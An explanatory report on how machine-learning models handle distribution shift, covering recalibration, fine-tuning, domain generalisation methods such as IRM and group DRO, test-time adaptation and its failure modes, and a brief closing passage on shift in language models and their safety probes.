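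A Stein test can make better use of unequal samples by estimating the score from the larger one. Xu and Reinert use the large sample to estimate each feature's score given the other features, then average over the small sample. With samples of 800 and 200 images, their test distinguished CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 in 92% of trials, compared with 83% for MMDAgg. A hospital with thousands of old records and 50 new ones could detect a shift this way. Von Seeger and colleagues do the reverse and estimate the score from the small sample.

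### Moving a threshold or recalibrating with a few labels

When only a few diagnoses have been confirmed, the simplest repair is to move the alarm threshold, as the hospitals with locally tuned sepsis models had to do. The sensitivity at a given threshold can be estimated only from sick patients. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 20 sick patients and 4 with 100. Finding 100 sick patients requires labelling about 1,000 randomly chosen patients if the prevalence is 10%, and about 5,000 if it is 2%.

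Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities with one or two adjustable numbers:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Under pure label shift, b stays at 1 and a is the logarithm of the factor by which the earlier correction from unlabelled cases multiplies the odds. *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) proves that a network whose probabilities are accurate on the source needs only new constants in its last layer to adapt to such a shift.

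If the hospital instead estimates a from n labelled patients, the standard error of a is at least 1/√(nπ(1 − π)), where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, 100 labels estimate the odds only to within a factor of about 1.9, with 95% confidence, and 1,000 labels to within a factor of about 1.2. Estimating b as well takes more data.

If b is positive, neither repair changes how the model ranks patients, so a model that ranks the new patients badly needs a more extensive change.

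### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines features into a prediction. Retraining only this layer can change the ranking while keeping the features learned from the large source dataset. According to *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023), earlier studies got excellent results this way, but they used large amounts of target data. The paper's method combines the few target embeddings with source embeddings.

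The danger with few labels is overfitting. With two classes and 256 features, the last layer has 257 parameters and can usually fit even random labels perfectly for up to 257 patients. Penalizing differences between its parameters and those of the source layer reduces this risk.

For a pure label shift, retraining the layer is unnecessary. *Online Label Shift* (2023) compared retraining with reweighting the classifier's outputs to match the estimated label frequencies. Retraining was often worse and at best similar, even though it used all the held-out labelled data.

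Some shifts also destroy information before it reaches the last layer. Suppose a feature equals the input x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A new scanner reverses the sign, so inputs of 1 and 2 arrive as −1 and −2. Both now give a feature of 0, so no change to the last layer can separate them, but reversing the sign of one weight in the first layer repairs the model. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves that, in two-layer networks, tuning the first layer is better for shifts close to the input, like this one, and tuning the last layer is better for shifts close to the output.

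### Fine-tuning the whole network

Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so it can in principle handle both kinds of shift. But an image network such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and a handful of labelled examples is too few to set most of them reliably. Fine-tuning can therefore damage features that worked well.

Fine-tuning every layer can fit the few labelled cases perfectly and still give wrong answers on new ones, as a small two-layer model illustrates. The model multiplies two inputs by first-layer weights of 1 and 1, adds the results and multiplies the sum by a last-layer weight of 1. At the new site every correct answer is twice as large, but the second input is 0 in all the labelled cases. Retraining only the last layer gives it a weight of 2, which is right for every case. Fine-tuning both layers in small steps instead raises the last weight and the first input's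 weight to 1.41 each. Their product is 2, so the model fits the labelled cases perfectly. But the second input's weight is still 1, so a new patient with inputs 0 and 1 gets an answer of 1.41 instead of 2.

Even 1,000 labeled examples may help little when the new cases are harder rather than systematically different. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 to the original 50,000 training images and retrained a network from scratch. Its accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10.1 images was 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. These differences are well within the sampling error of about 1 point. The new images made up only 2% of the training data, so fine-tuning on them alone might have had a larger effect.

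The number of labels needed for last-layer retraining or fine-tuning depends on the features and the kind of shift, so a hospital has to test each option on labelled patients not used for training. It makes sense to start with recalibration and adopt a larger change only if it does better, but this is hard to establish with a small test set. If the old and new versions disagree on 10 of 100 test patients, the new one has to be right about at least nine of those 10 for its improvement to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test.

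## What can be done in training, before any target data exist?

A company that sells a diagnostic model to hundreds of hospitals cannot collect data from all of them before training the model. Domain generalisation is training for environments from which no data are available. Developers usually have labelled data from several source environments, such as different hospitals, scanners or years, and hope that a pattern found in all of them will also hold in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

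### The coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a problem in which ordinary training fails. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape gives the right label in 75% of cases. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one source environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the target.

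| Rule | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) produces a model that relies on colour because colour gives fewer errors on the pooled source data. Even when both clues are available, the best rule for the source data follows colour, which is right 65% of the time when the two disagree. Following colour instead of the other clue raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on the source data but lowers it by 65 on the target.

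In the experiment, a network trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate on the source and 17.1% accurate on the target. The same kind of network trained on grey images, where it could not rely on colour, reached 73.0% on the target.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The source data contain a hint that colour is unreliable, because its agreement with the label differs between the two environments. Pooling and shuffling the data destroys this information. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate and looks for features Φ for which one classifier w is the best choice in all of them:

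minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every source environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying the classifier to the features. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is ½(output − label)², and a model outputs +c or −c depending on the colour. The best c is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. If the model uses shape instead, the best c is 0.5 in both environments, so the condition is met.

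Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how fast the loss would change if w moved:

minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero in any environment where the output already has the best scale. For the colour rule with c = 0.7, the slopes are +0.07 and −0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. For the shape rule, both slopes are zero. The colour rule's total loss is 0.24 lower, so λ must be at least 25 for the shape rule to have the lower loss once the penalty is added. The choice of λ matters a great deal in practice. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a λ of about 91,000, found by a random search of 50 trials.

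With that setting, IRM was 70.8% accurate on the source and 66.9% accurate on the target. Its target accuracy was much higher than ERM's but below the 75% possible using shape alone.

IRM requires developers to know which environment each case came from, and the spurious correlation has to vary between those environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, IRM would not penalise a model for using it.

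Two environments were enough for the digits, but IRM may need many more on real data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have a relation that varies by environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more source environments than varying features. Each environment adds one condition, and with too few conditions some combination of the varying features can satisfy them all. With 10 hospitals and 20 features that vary between hospitals, IRM would still use some of those features.

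The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can be almost optimal under the penalty and match the right predictor near the source environments, yet behave like ERM everywhere else. If the correlations reverse in the target, its accuracy there is close to zero.

A predictor can also satisfy the penalty by accident, because the penalty depends on only one number per environment, the scale of the output, so overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases, while colour agrees with it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two source environments and 10% of target cases. The table converts the outputs of the paper's predictors to probabilities for a digit whose shape and colour indicate different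 labels.

| Method | Probability given to the label that shape suggests | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, exact condition | 90% | 0.18 |
| ERM | 72% | 0.28 |
| IRM, scale condition only | 65% | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ERM does. All three predictors choose the same labels here, so the harm is in their confidence. The example also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, shape might be right in 75.3% of cases in one environment and 74.6% in the other, and a strict test of invariance would then reject shape too.

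### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Another approach is to protect the group of cases on which the model does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss in any group:

minimise over models: maximum over groups g of [average loss in group g]

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. They assume that every source case has a known group and that the target is some mixture of those groups. If a model's true error is at most 20% in every group, it is at most 20% in any mixture of them. This guarantee does not cover patients or scanners that belong to none of the groups.

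Whether group DRO works depends on the choice of groups. In the digit problem, if the groups are the two source environments, the colour rule is right at least 80% of the time in each, so group DRO still produces a model that uses colour rather than shape. In a related general result, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst error across environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them, and group DRO produces a model that uses shape. Someone therefore has to suspect the shortcut and record it in the source data.

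Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

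| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made little or no difference on two of the three datasets. Like importance weighting, it can stop having an effect once a large network fits every training example, because almost no loss is left in any group. Stopping early prevents a perfect fit, and so did a strong L2 penalty on the two image datasets. Average accuracy was at most 3 points lower than with ERM stopped at the same time.

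Small groups remain a problem because a model can do well on their few training cases and badly on new ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test cases in the smallest group, and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases, where C is a constant chosen before training, to give small groups more weight.

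### Altering the images and averaging the weights

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the source cases. If colour predicts the label in a set of digit images, recolouring every digit at random removes that link, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has to use shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal". It works when developers correctly guess what will change, as they might with stain colours in pathology. It can do harm if the removed feature was useful.

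Weight averaging, which requires no such guess, replaces the final network's parameters with their average over several points in training. This evens out some of the peculiarities of the parameters at any single point.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods but tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine methods on equal terms in a test suite called DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. They trained on all but one environment, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each environment. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

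No method clearly beat ERM, which averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best method, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. On four of the datasets, ERM beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The researchers attribute this mainly to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

The results depended on how the researchers chose the settings:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
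|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the source environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A source environment left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The target | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The digit scores average over three targets, including the two where colour helps, so they are not comparable with the earlier 17.1%. IRM's large advantage on the digits appeared only when the researchers used target labels to choose the settings. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out source data favours the wrong model, because a model that follows colour scores about 85% there, while one that ignores it scores about 75%. Holding out one of the two source environments does not help either, because IRM works by comparing environments and would have only one left.

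Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Their result does not show that the special methods are useless against shortcuts, because many popular benchmarks do not penalise shortcuts.

### Later benchmarks

Part of ERM's success in DomainBed may come from pretraining. For all but the digit datasets, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which resemble some of the target environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared retraining only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network. On Office-Home, retraining the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 65.5%, so fitting the rest of the network to the source environments lowered accuracy. When the network had been pretrained on images without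 labels, retraining the last layer gave 43.4% and full fine-tuning gave 57.3%. On PACS, which includes sketches and cartoons, full fine-tuning was 18 points better even with the labelled pretraining.

Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels and testing each trained model on several targets, so that training methods can be compared more cleanly. A hospital has no reason to give up useful pretraining, but it should not credit the training method with accuracy that came from the pretrained network.

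*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight special methods. The table gives average accuracy on environments left out of training, except in the last column, where the network learned from the target itself.

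| Task | ERM | Best special method | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures (HAC) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Actions in other kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults under other operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal and stress that no method was best everywhere. MBCD, which uses a running average of a network's weights to guide its training, had the highest average accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens and the lowest on motor faults. Their tables also support a more favourable reading, since three of the eight methods had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several source environments. One of the three, MOOSA, was ahead by 1 to 8 points. That is a better result than any method achieved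 in DomainBed.

The gains are small compared with the remaining losses. Under one operating condition of the motors, ERM was 42% accurate and the best method 51%, while a network trained on that condition was almost perfect. Accuracy on new environments also did not guarantee robustness to faulty sensors. On HAC, blurring the video lowered every method's accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and removing it lowered accuracy by 37 to 44 points.

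The number of source environments also affected accuracy. When trained on a single operating condition, the networks were between 2% and 18% accurate on one of the others. Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the success with several environments comes from their wider coverage rather than the training method. If so, a developer with a limited budget may gain more from adding a hospital to the source data than from replacing ERM.

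### Do very large training sets solve the problem?

Training data from the web cover the widest range of conditions. CLIP learns from such data to match images with their captions, and it can classify images for which it had no specific training. On HAC, the largest version Dong and colleagues tested reached 91.1% accuracy without learning from any of the source environments, 20 percentage points above the best specialized method. On EPIC-Kitchens, which shows fine-grained actions filmed from the cook's point of view, none of the five general models they tested exceeded 40%, while ERM reached 60%.

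CLIP's success with drawings and cartoons could mean that it generalises from photographs, or that its training data already contained many drawings and cartoons. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated the two explanations. The researchers started with about 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers that picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the picks were right. They also removed misplaced images from the standard test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different selections of 57 million images.

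| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The third row is the best control because its mixture differs from the first row's training set only in having renditions in place of some natural images. The random web images also include many ambiguous ones, which might have helped. The ratio between the first two rows' accuracies on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so a larger set of natural images would probably not close the gap.

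An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 11 million renditions, such as sketches, left in that study's data. A sketch of a dog can teach a model what sketches look like even if it doesn't duplicate any test image.

Natural images helped somewhat. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The experiment covers one kind of shift and a fairly small version of CLIP, but it suggests that web-scale training works largely because the training data include inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar. This helps users whose images resemble something on the web, but hospital scans, factory sensor readings and other specialised data may not resemble anything there.

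### Making pathology models less sensitive to the hospital

Pathology foundation models have also learned from huge collections of images, yet their embeddings still reveal which medical centre a tissue sample came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten of these models without labels to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. The average robustness index, which compares how strongly tissue type and medical centre shape the embeddings, rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

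| Model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of one dataset from five medical centres formed clusters that partly matched the centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained a tumour. After fine-tuning, the clusters largely matched tumour status and no longer matched the centres. The fine-tuning data included none of these centres, so the improvement carried over to new ones.

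Removing information about the scanner could also have removed information about the disease, but the models did slightly better on other tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The paper's headline figure, a 43% improvement in performance, is much larger because it measures how far the models rose in rank on three leaderboards. A small gain can move a model past several others with similar scores.

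Some sensitivity remains, as Phikon's index on the five-centre dataset rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues also acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a classifier works after a shift. To measure that, a developer would have to train a tumour classifier on the new embeddings from some hospitals and test it on patients from another.

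## Can a model adapt to new data while it is in use?

Even a carefully trained model may receive data from a scanner or a group of patients unlike any in its training data. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, usually in small batches. Unlike adaptation methods used before deployment, it typically does not need the original training data, and the model keeps making predictions while it is being updated.

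### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each of the network's internal features (called channels) in two steps:

normalised value = (value − μ) / σ

output = γ × normalised value + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns γ and β during training. A deployed network normally keeps all four numbers fixed.

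The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes each channel's normalization statistics, the mean μ and standard deviation σ, from each incoming batch. Suppose a channel has μ = 10 and σ = 2 on the source scans, and a new scanner halves every value and adds 1. A value that would have been 12 is now 7, which the old statistics normalize to −1.5 instead of +1. The new scanner's values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so the recomputed statistics normalize 7 to +1.

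This repair relies on each batch containing roughly the same mix of cases as the source data. Suppose the channel's value is 12 for tumours and 8 for healthy tissue, and half the source scans show tumours. In a batch that contains only tumours, the mean is 12, so every scan gets a normalised value of 0, which was halfway between the two groups in the source data. Renormalising has removed the information the classifier needs.

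### Making predictions more confident

The best-known method, Tent, adds a second step. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the entropy of a prediction as a measure of its uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, H is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0.06 for 99% and 1%. After predicting the labels of a batch, Tent changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy, then uses the updated network for the next batch. The γ and β values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay as they were after training.

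On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe level of artificial corruption, the network was 59.2% accurate without adaptation, 82.7% with renormalisation and 85.7% with Tent.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) also found that renormalising supplies most of Tent's gain. The tests covered 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Renormalising alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Both methods lowered accuracy in a few of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

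### When confidence is a poor guide

Confidence can serve as a proxy for correctness if a model's more confident predictions are more often right. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on corrupted images, where entropy also rose with the severity of the corruption. If most predictions are already right, separating the classes more clearly tends to reduce both entropy and errors.

If many predictions are wrong, the same step can reinforce the mistakes. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent lowered its accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%. Confidence is also misleading when a model relies on a spurious correlation, as with the models that confidently classified blond men as not blond.

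Equally confident models can differ greatly in accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a successor to Tent, five times on the same kind of blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%, so an operator could not have picked the best run from entropy alone.

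Adaptation also makes the model's confidence less reliable. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* that the gap between confidence and accuracy tripled while Tent adapted to images with a constant type of noise. A hospital that refers cases to a doctor when the model is uncertain might therefore refer fewer and fewer, even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

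### Test-time training

Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced, replaces the entropy with a second task. During training, the network learns both to classify images and to recognise how far each image has been rotated. The two tasks share part of the network. In use, the software rotates each incoming image by a known angle, so the network can keep training on the rotation task without labels. According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), methods of this kind update only the shared part.

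A hospital cannot add test-time training to a finished model, because the developers have to include the second task in the original training. The task also has to suit the images, since too much progress on it can harm classification. In the CIFAR-10 test by Wang and colleagues, test-time training reached 82.5% accuracy, about the same as renormalising.

### How a model collapses to one class

A model can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by giving the most likely class a probability of 1. Tent tries to avoid this by adjusting parameters that a whole batch shares. But the model can still trivially minimize entropy across the batch by assigning every case to the same class with complete confidence.

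Suppose a model gives each cat a score of 2 and each dog a score of −2, then adds an adjustable number b. It answers "cat" if the total is positive, and the total is the log odds of that answer. A batch contains three cats and one dog:

| b | Total for each cat | Total for the dog | Average entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.37 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.29 | 4 of 4 |
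| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

Raising b makes the predictions for the three cats more certain and the prediction for the dog less certain, but the effect on the cats is larger. If such batches keep arriving, b keeps rising and the model eventually calls every animal a cat. In a balanced batch the two effects cancel at b = 0, and after a small shift, balanced batches bring b back to 0. Once b exceeds about 1.6, though, even balanced batches raise it further, so the model does not recover when the usual mix of animals returns.

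A batch of one image is an extreme case, because it contains no image from another class to offset its effect. Networks that use group or layer normalisation calculate μ and σ within each image. This avoids unrepresentative batch statistics, but the model can still collapse.

Shamsi and colleagues tested such networks on severely corrupted ImageNet images with unbalanced labels. A ResNet-50 network was on average 30.6% accurate without adaptation, 21.2% with Tent and 41.7% with DeYO. On foggy images, however, both methods were only about 1% accurate, compared with 33.6% for the unadapted network. Tent raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 53.1% but lowered its accuracy on snowy images from 15.8% to 4.3%. When images arrived one at a time, the transformer's average accuracy with Tent was 51.6%. Adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters and averaging their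 predictions raised it to as much as 63.4%.

Several of Tent's successors have safeguards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from images with low entropy, and SAR, which looks for parameters near which the entropy does not change sharply.

A filter for unreliable images can also stop adaptation almost entirely. In the 75 conditions Guha Majumdar and Saha tested, EATA's accuracy differed from that of renormalising alone by an average of only 0.09 points. They attribute this to the filter, but another setting may be responsible. EATA also skips images whose predictions are too similar to the average of earlier ones, and they set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, to the average, so EATA would soon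 skip nearly every image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03, so EATA would not skip that image.

### Images that arrive in order

Most tests shuffle the images, but a camera records many similar frames in a row. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from tracklets, which are sequences of frames that follow one object through a video, so a batch of 64 images may show only one object. The benchmark has more than 220,000 images of 21 kinds of object, with noise, blur or other corruptions added.

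The table gives accuracy for Tent, SHOT-IM and RoTTA. SHOT-IM rewards predictions that are confident but varied across the batch. RoTTA stores a balanced selection of recent images and learns from them.

| Order of the images | Unadapted | Tent | SHOT-IM | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one frame per object | 37.6% | 53.2% | 60.7% | 46.6% |
| Whole tracklets in random order | – | 6.0% | 5.3% | 48.7% |
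| Whole tracklets, similar objects together | – | 6.0% | 4.9% | 20.7% |

Random guessing among 21 classes would be right 4.8% of the time, so Tent and SHOT-IM were almost useless on tracklets. The researchers report the unadapted model's accuracy, 37.6%, only for shuffled frames. Image order does not affect a fixed model, so this figure is a reasonable baseline for the other rows, although those tests use more frames of each object. Against that baseline, only RoTTA improved accuracy when tracklets came in random order, and no method in the table improved it when similar objects came together.

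In a smaller experiment, Alhuwaider and colleagues repeated images within each CIFAR-10 batch to imitate video. The unadapted model was 55.9% accurate, but the six adaptation methods lowered its accuracy to between 10.9% and 33.2%.

Part of the problem is that RoTTA's store of images starts empty and has no examples of classes that have not yet appeared. Filling it with artificial images of every class raised RoTTA's accuracy in the hardest test from 20.7% to 24.5%, still well below 37.6%. The same change helped SHOT-IM much more on tracklets in random order, raising its accuracy from 6.6% with an initially empty store to 51.1%.

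### Mixed shifts and delays

A server that handles requests from many devices may receive foggy photographs, sketches and ordinary pictures in the same batch. The best parameter changes differ between these kinds of image. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps several sets of adjustments to the normalisation parameters and trains a small router to choose one for each image.

They tested the method on three mixtures. The first contains only corrupted ImageNet photographs. The second, "potpourri", adds artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs, and the third, "potpourri+", also includes ordinary ImageNet images. The table gives results for a vision transformer, with running times measured on potpourri+.

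| Method | Corrupted images | Potpourri | Potpourri+ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 1.0 |
| Tent | 63.2% | 61.0% | 62.3% | 2.3 |
| EATA | 64.3% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 2.4 |
| CoTTA | 60.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 8.0 |
| MoETTA | 67.2% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 2.5 |

Every method tested improved this network, so mixed shifts were much less harmful than tracklets. One likely reason is that the network normalises each image separately. But a method that helped one network could harm another. With a different architecture, a method called BECoTTA lowered accuracy on potpourri from 53.9% to 28.3%. MoETTA's average accuracy across the three mixtures fell to 21% without the part of its loss that spreads images evenly among the sets of adjustments.

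Slow adaptation takes computing time and can also leave data unprocessed. If a camera delivers batches twice as fast as a method can process them, half of the batches get no answer. To give as many right answers as a fixed model that keeps up, the method must be twice as accurate. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods under deadlines, penalties for delay and limited computing budgets. The method that was usually the most accurate without time limits was outperformed in 211 of 240 timed comparisons.

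### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

An operator needs to know when adaptation is no longer enough or has damaged the model. The risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas requires labels, and the label-free version by Amoukou and colleagues assumes a fixed model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* extends these tests so that they work on a changing model and don't require target labels.

The monitor flags a case if the model's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. The error rate then equals

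share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

Only the first share can be measured without target labels. The monitor subtracts the share of labelled source cases that the original model flagged but got right, and leaves out the last term. If 30% of target cases are flagged and that source share is 4%, the estimated error rate is at least 26%. The monitor applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to this estimate.

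The calculation is valid if the share of target cases that are flagged but predicted correctly is at most 4 percentage points larger than the share that are unflagged but predicted wrongly. Under this assumption, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments. Checking the assumption requires target labels. The method also does not guarantee an alarm when the model fails. For example, if all the cat and dog labels were swapped, the model's confidence would not change and the monitor might not raise an alarm.

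Tent makes predictions more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases. The method therefore reruns each adapted model on 1,000 labelled source cases and chooses a new threshold that best identifies its errors. This probably explains why the method can detect collapse. A collapsed model is also wrong on most source cases, so the new threshold flags almost everything.

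In the experiments, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images but raised one within 25 steps when the images had severe noise. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by making Tent's updates too large. It failed under severe shift for methods that adapt only the last layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with a measure of how close an image's features were to those typical of a class.

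### Validating a changing model

A hospital usually validates a model with one fixed set of parameters. Test-time adaptation changes some of those parameters after every batch, so the sensitivity and alarm threshold established during validation may no longer apply. Two hospitals that install the same product will soon run different models. A patient's result can also depend on whose scans arrived earlier or in the same batch, which makes a past decision hard to reproduce.

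Some methods improve predictions in use without this drawback. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish adaptation from test-time scaling, which uses more computation on a case, for example by generating several answers and comparing them. Scaling typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

A developer who wants continuous adaptation can validate the whole procedure by replaying recorded data in its original order, including long runs of similar patients. The developer can then compare the results with those of the unadapted model. Once the model is in use, the hospital can save the few parameters that change and the normalisation statistics with each batch, and return to the validated version if the monitor raises an alarm.

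For a stable change such as a new scanner, a simpler option is to recompute the normalisation statistics once from a large, representative sample of the hospital's scans and keep them fixed. Renormalising provided most of Tent's benefit on corrupted images, and it worked better with larger batches in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests. The hospital can then validate the model on labelled cases before using it.

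## How does shift affect language models and their safety monitors?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a prompt resembles something in a large language model's training data, because the model learns from much of the web and developers seldom publish the data. A hospital, by contrast, can list the patients its model learned from and check whether new patients differ from them. Good results on an unusual input don't show that the input was new to the model, as CLIP's success with sketches depended largely on the sketches in its training data. Training also has several stages, from web text to example conversations, and a prompt may be familiar from one stage but new to another. A prompt of a million tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) may consist of ordinary sentences and still be far longer than almost anything in the training data.

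Shift still harms language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that these models struggle with very long prompts and many-turn conversations, although large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust. An analyst who cannot define the source distribution can still test for shift by comparing this month's prompts with a chosen reference, such as last month's prompts.

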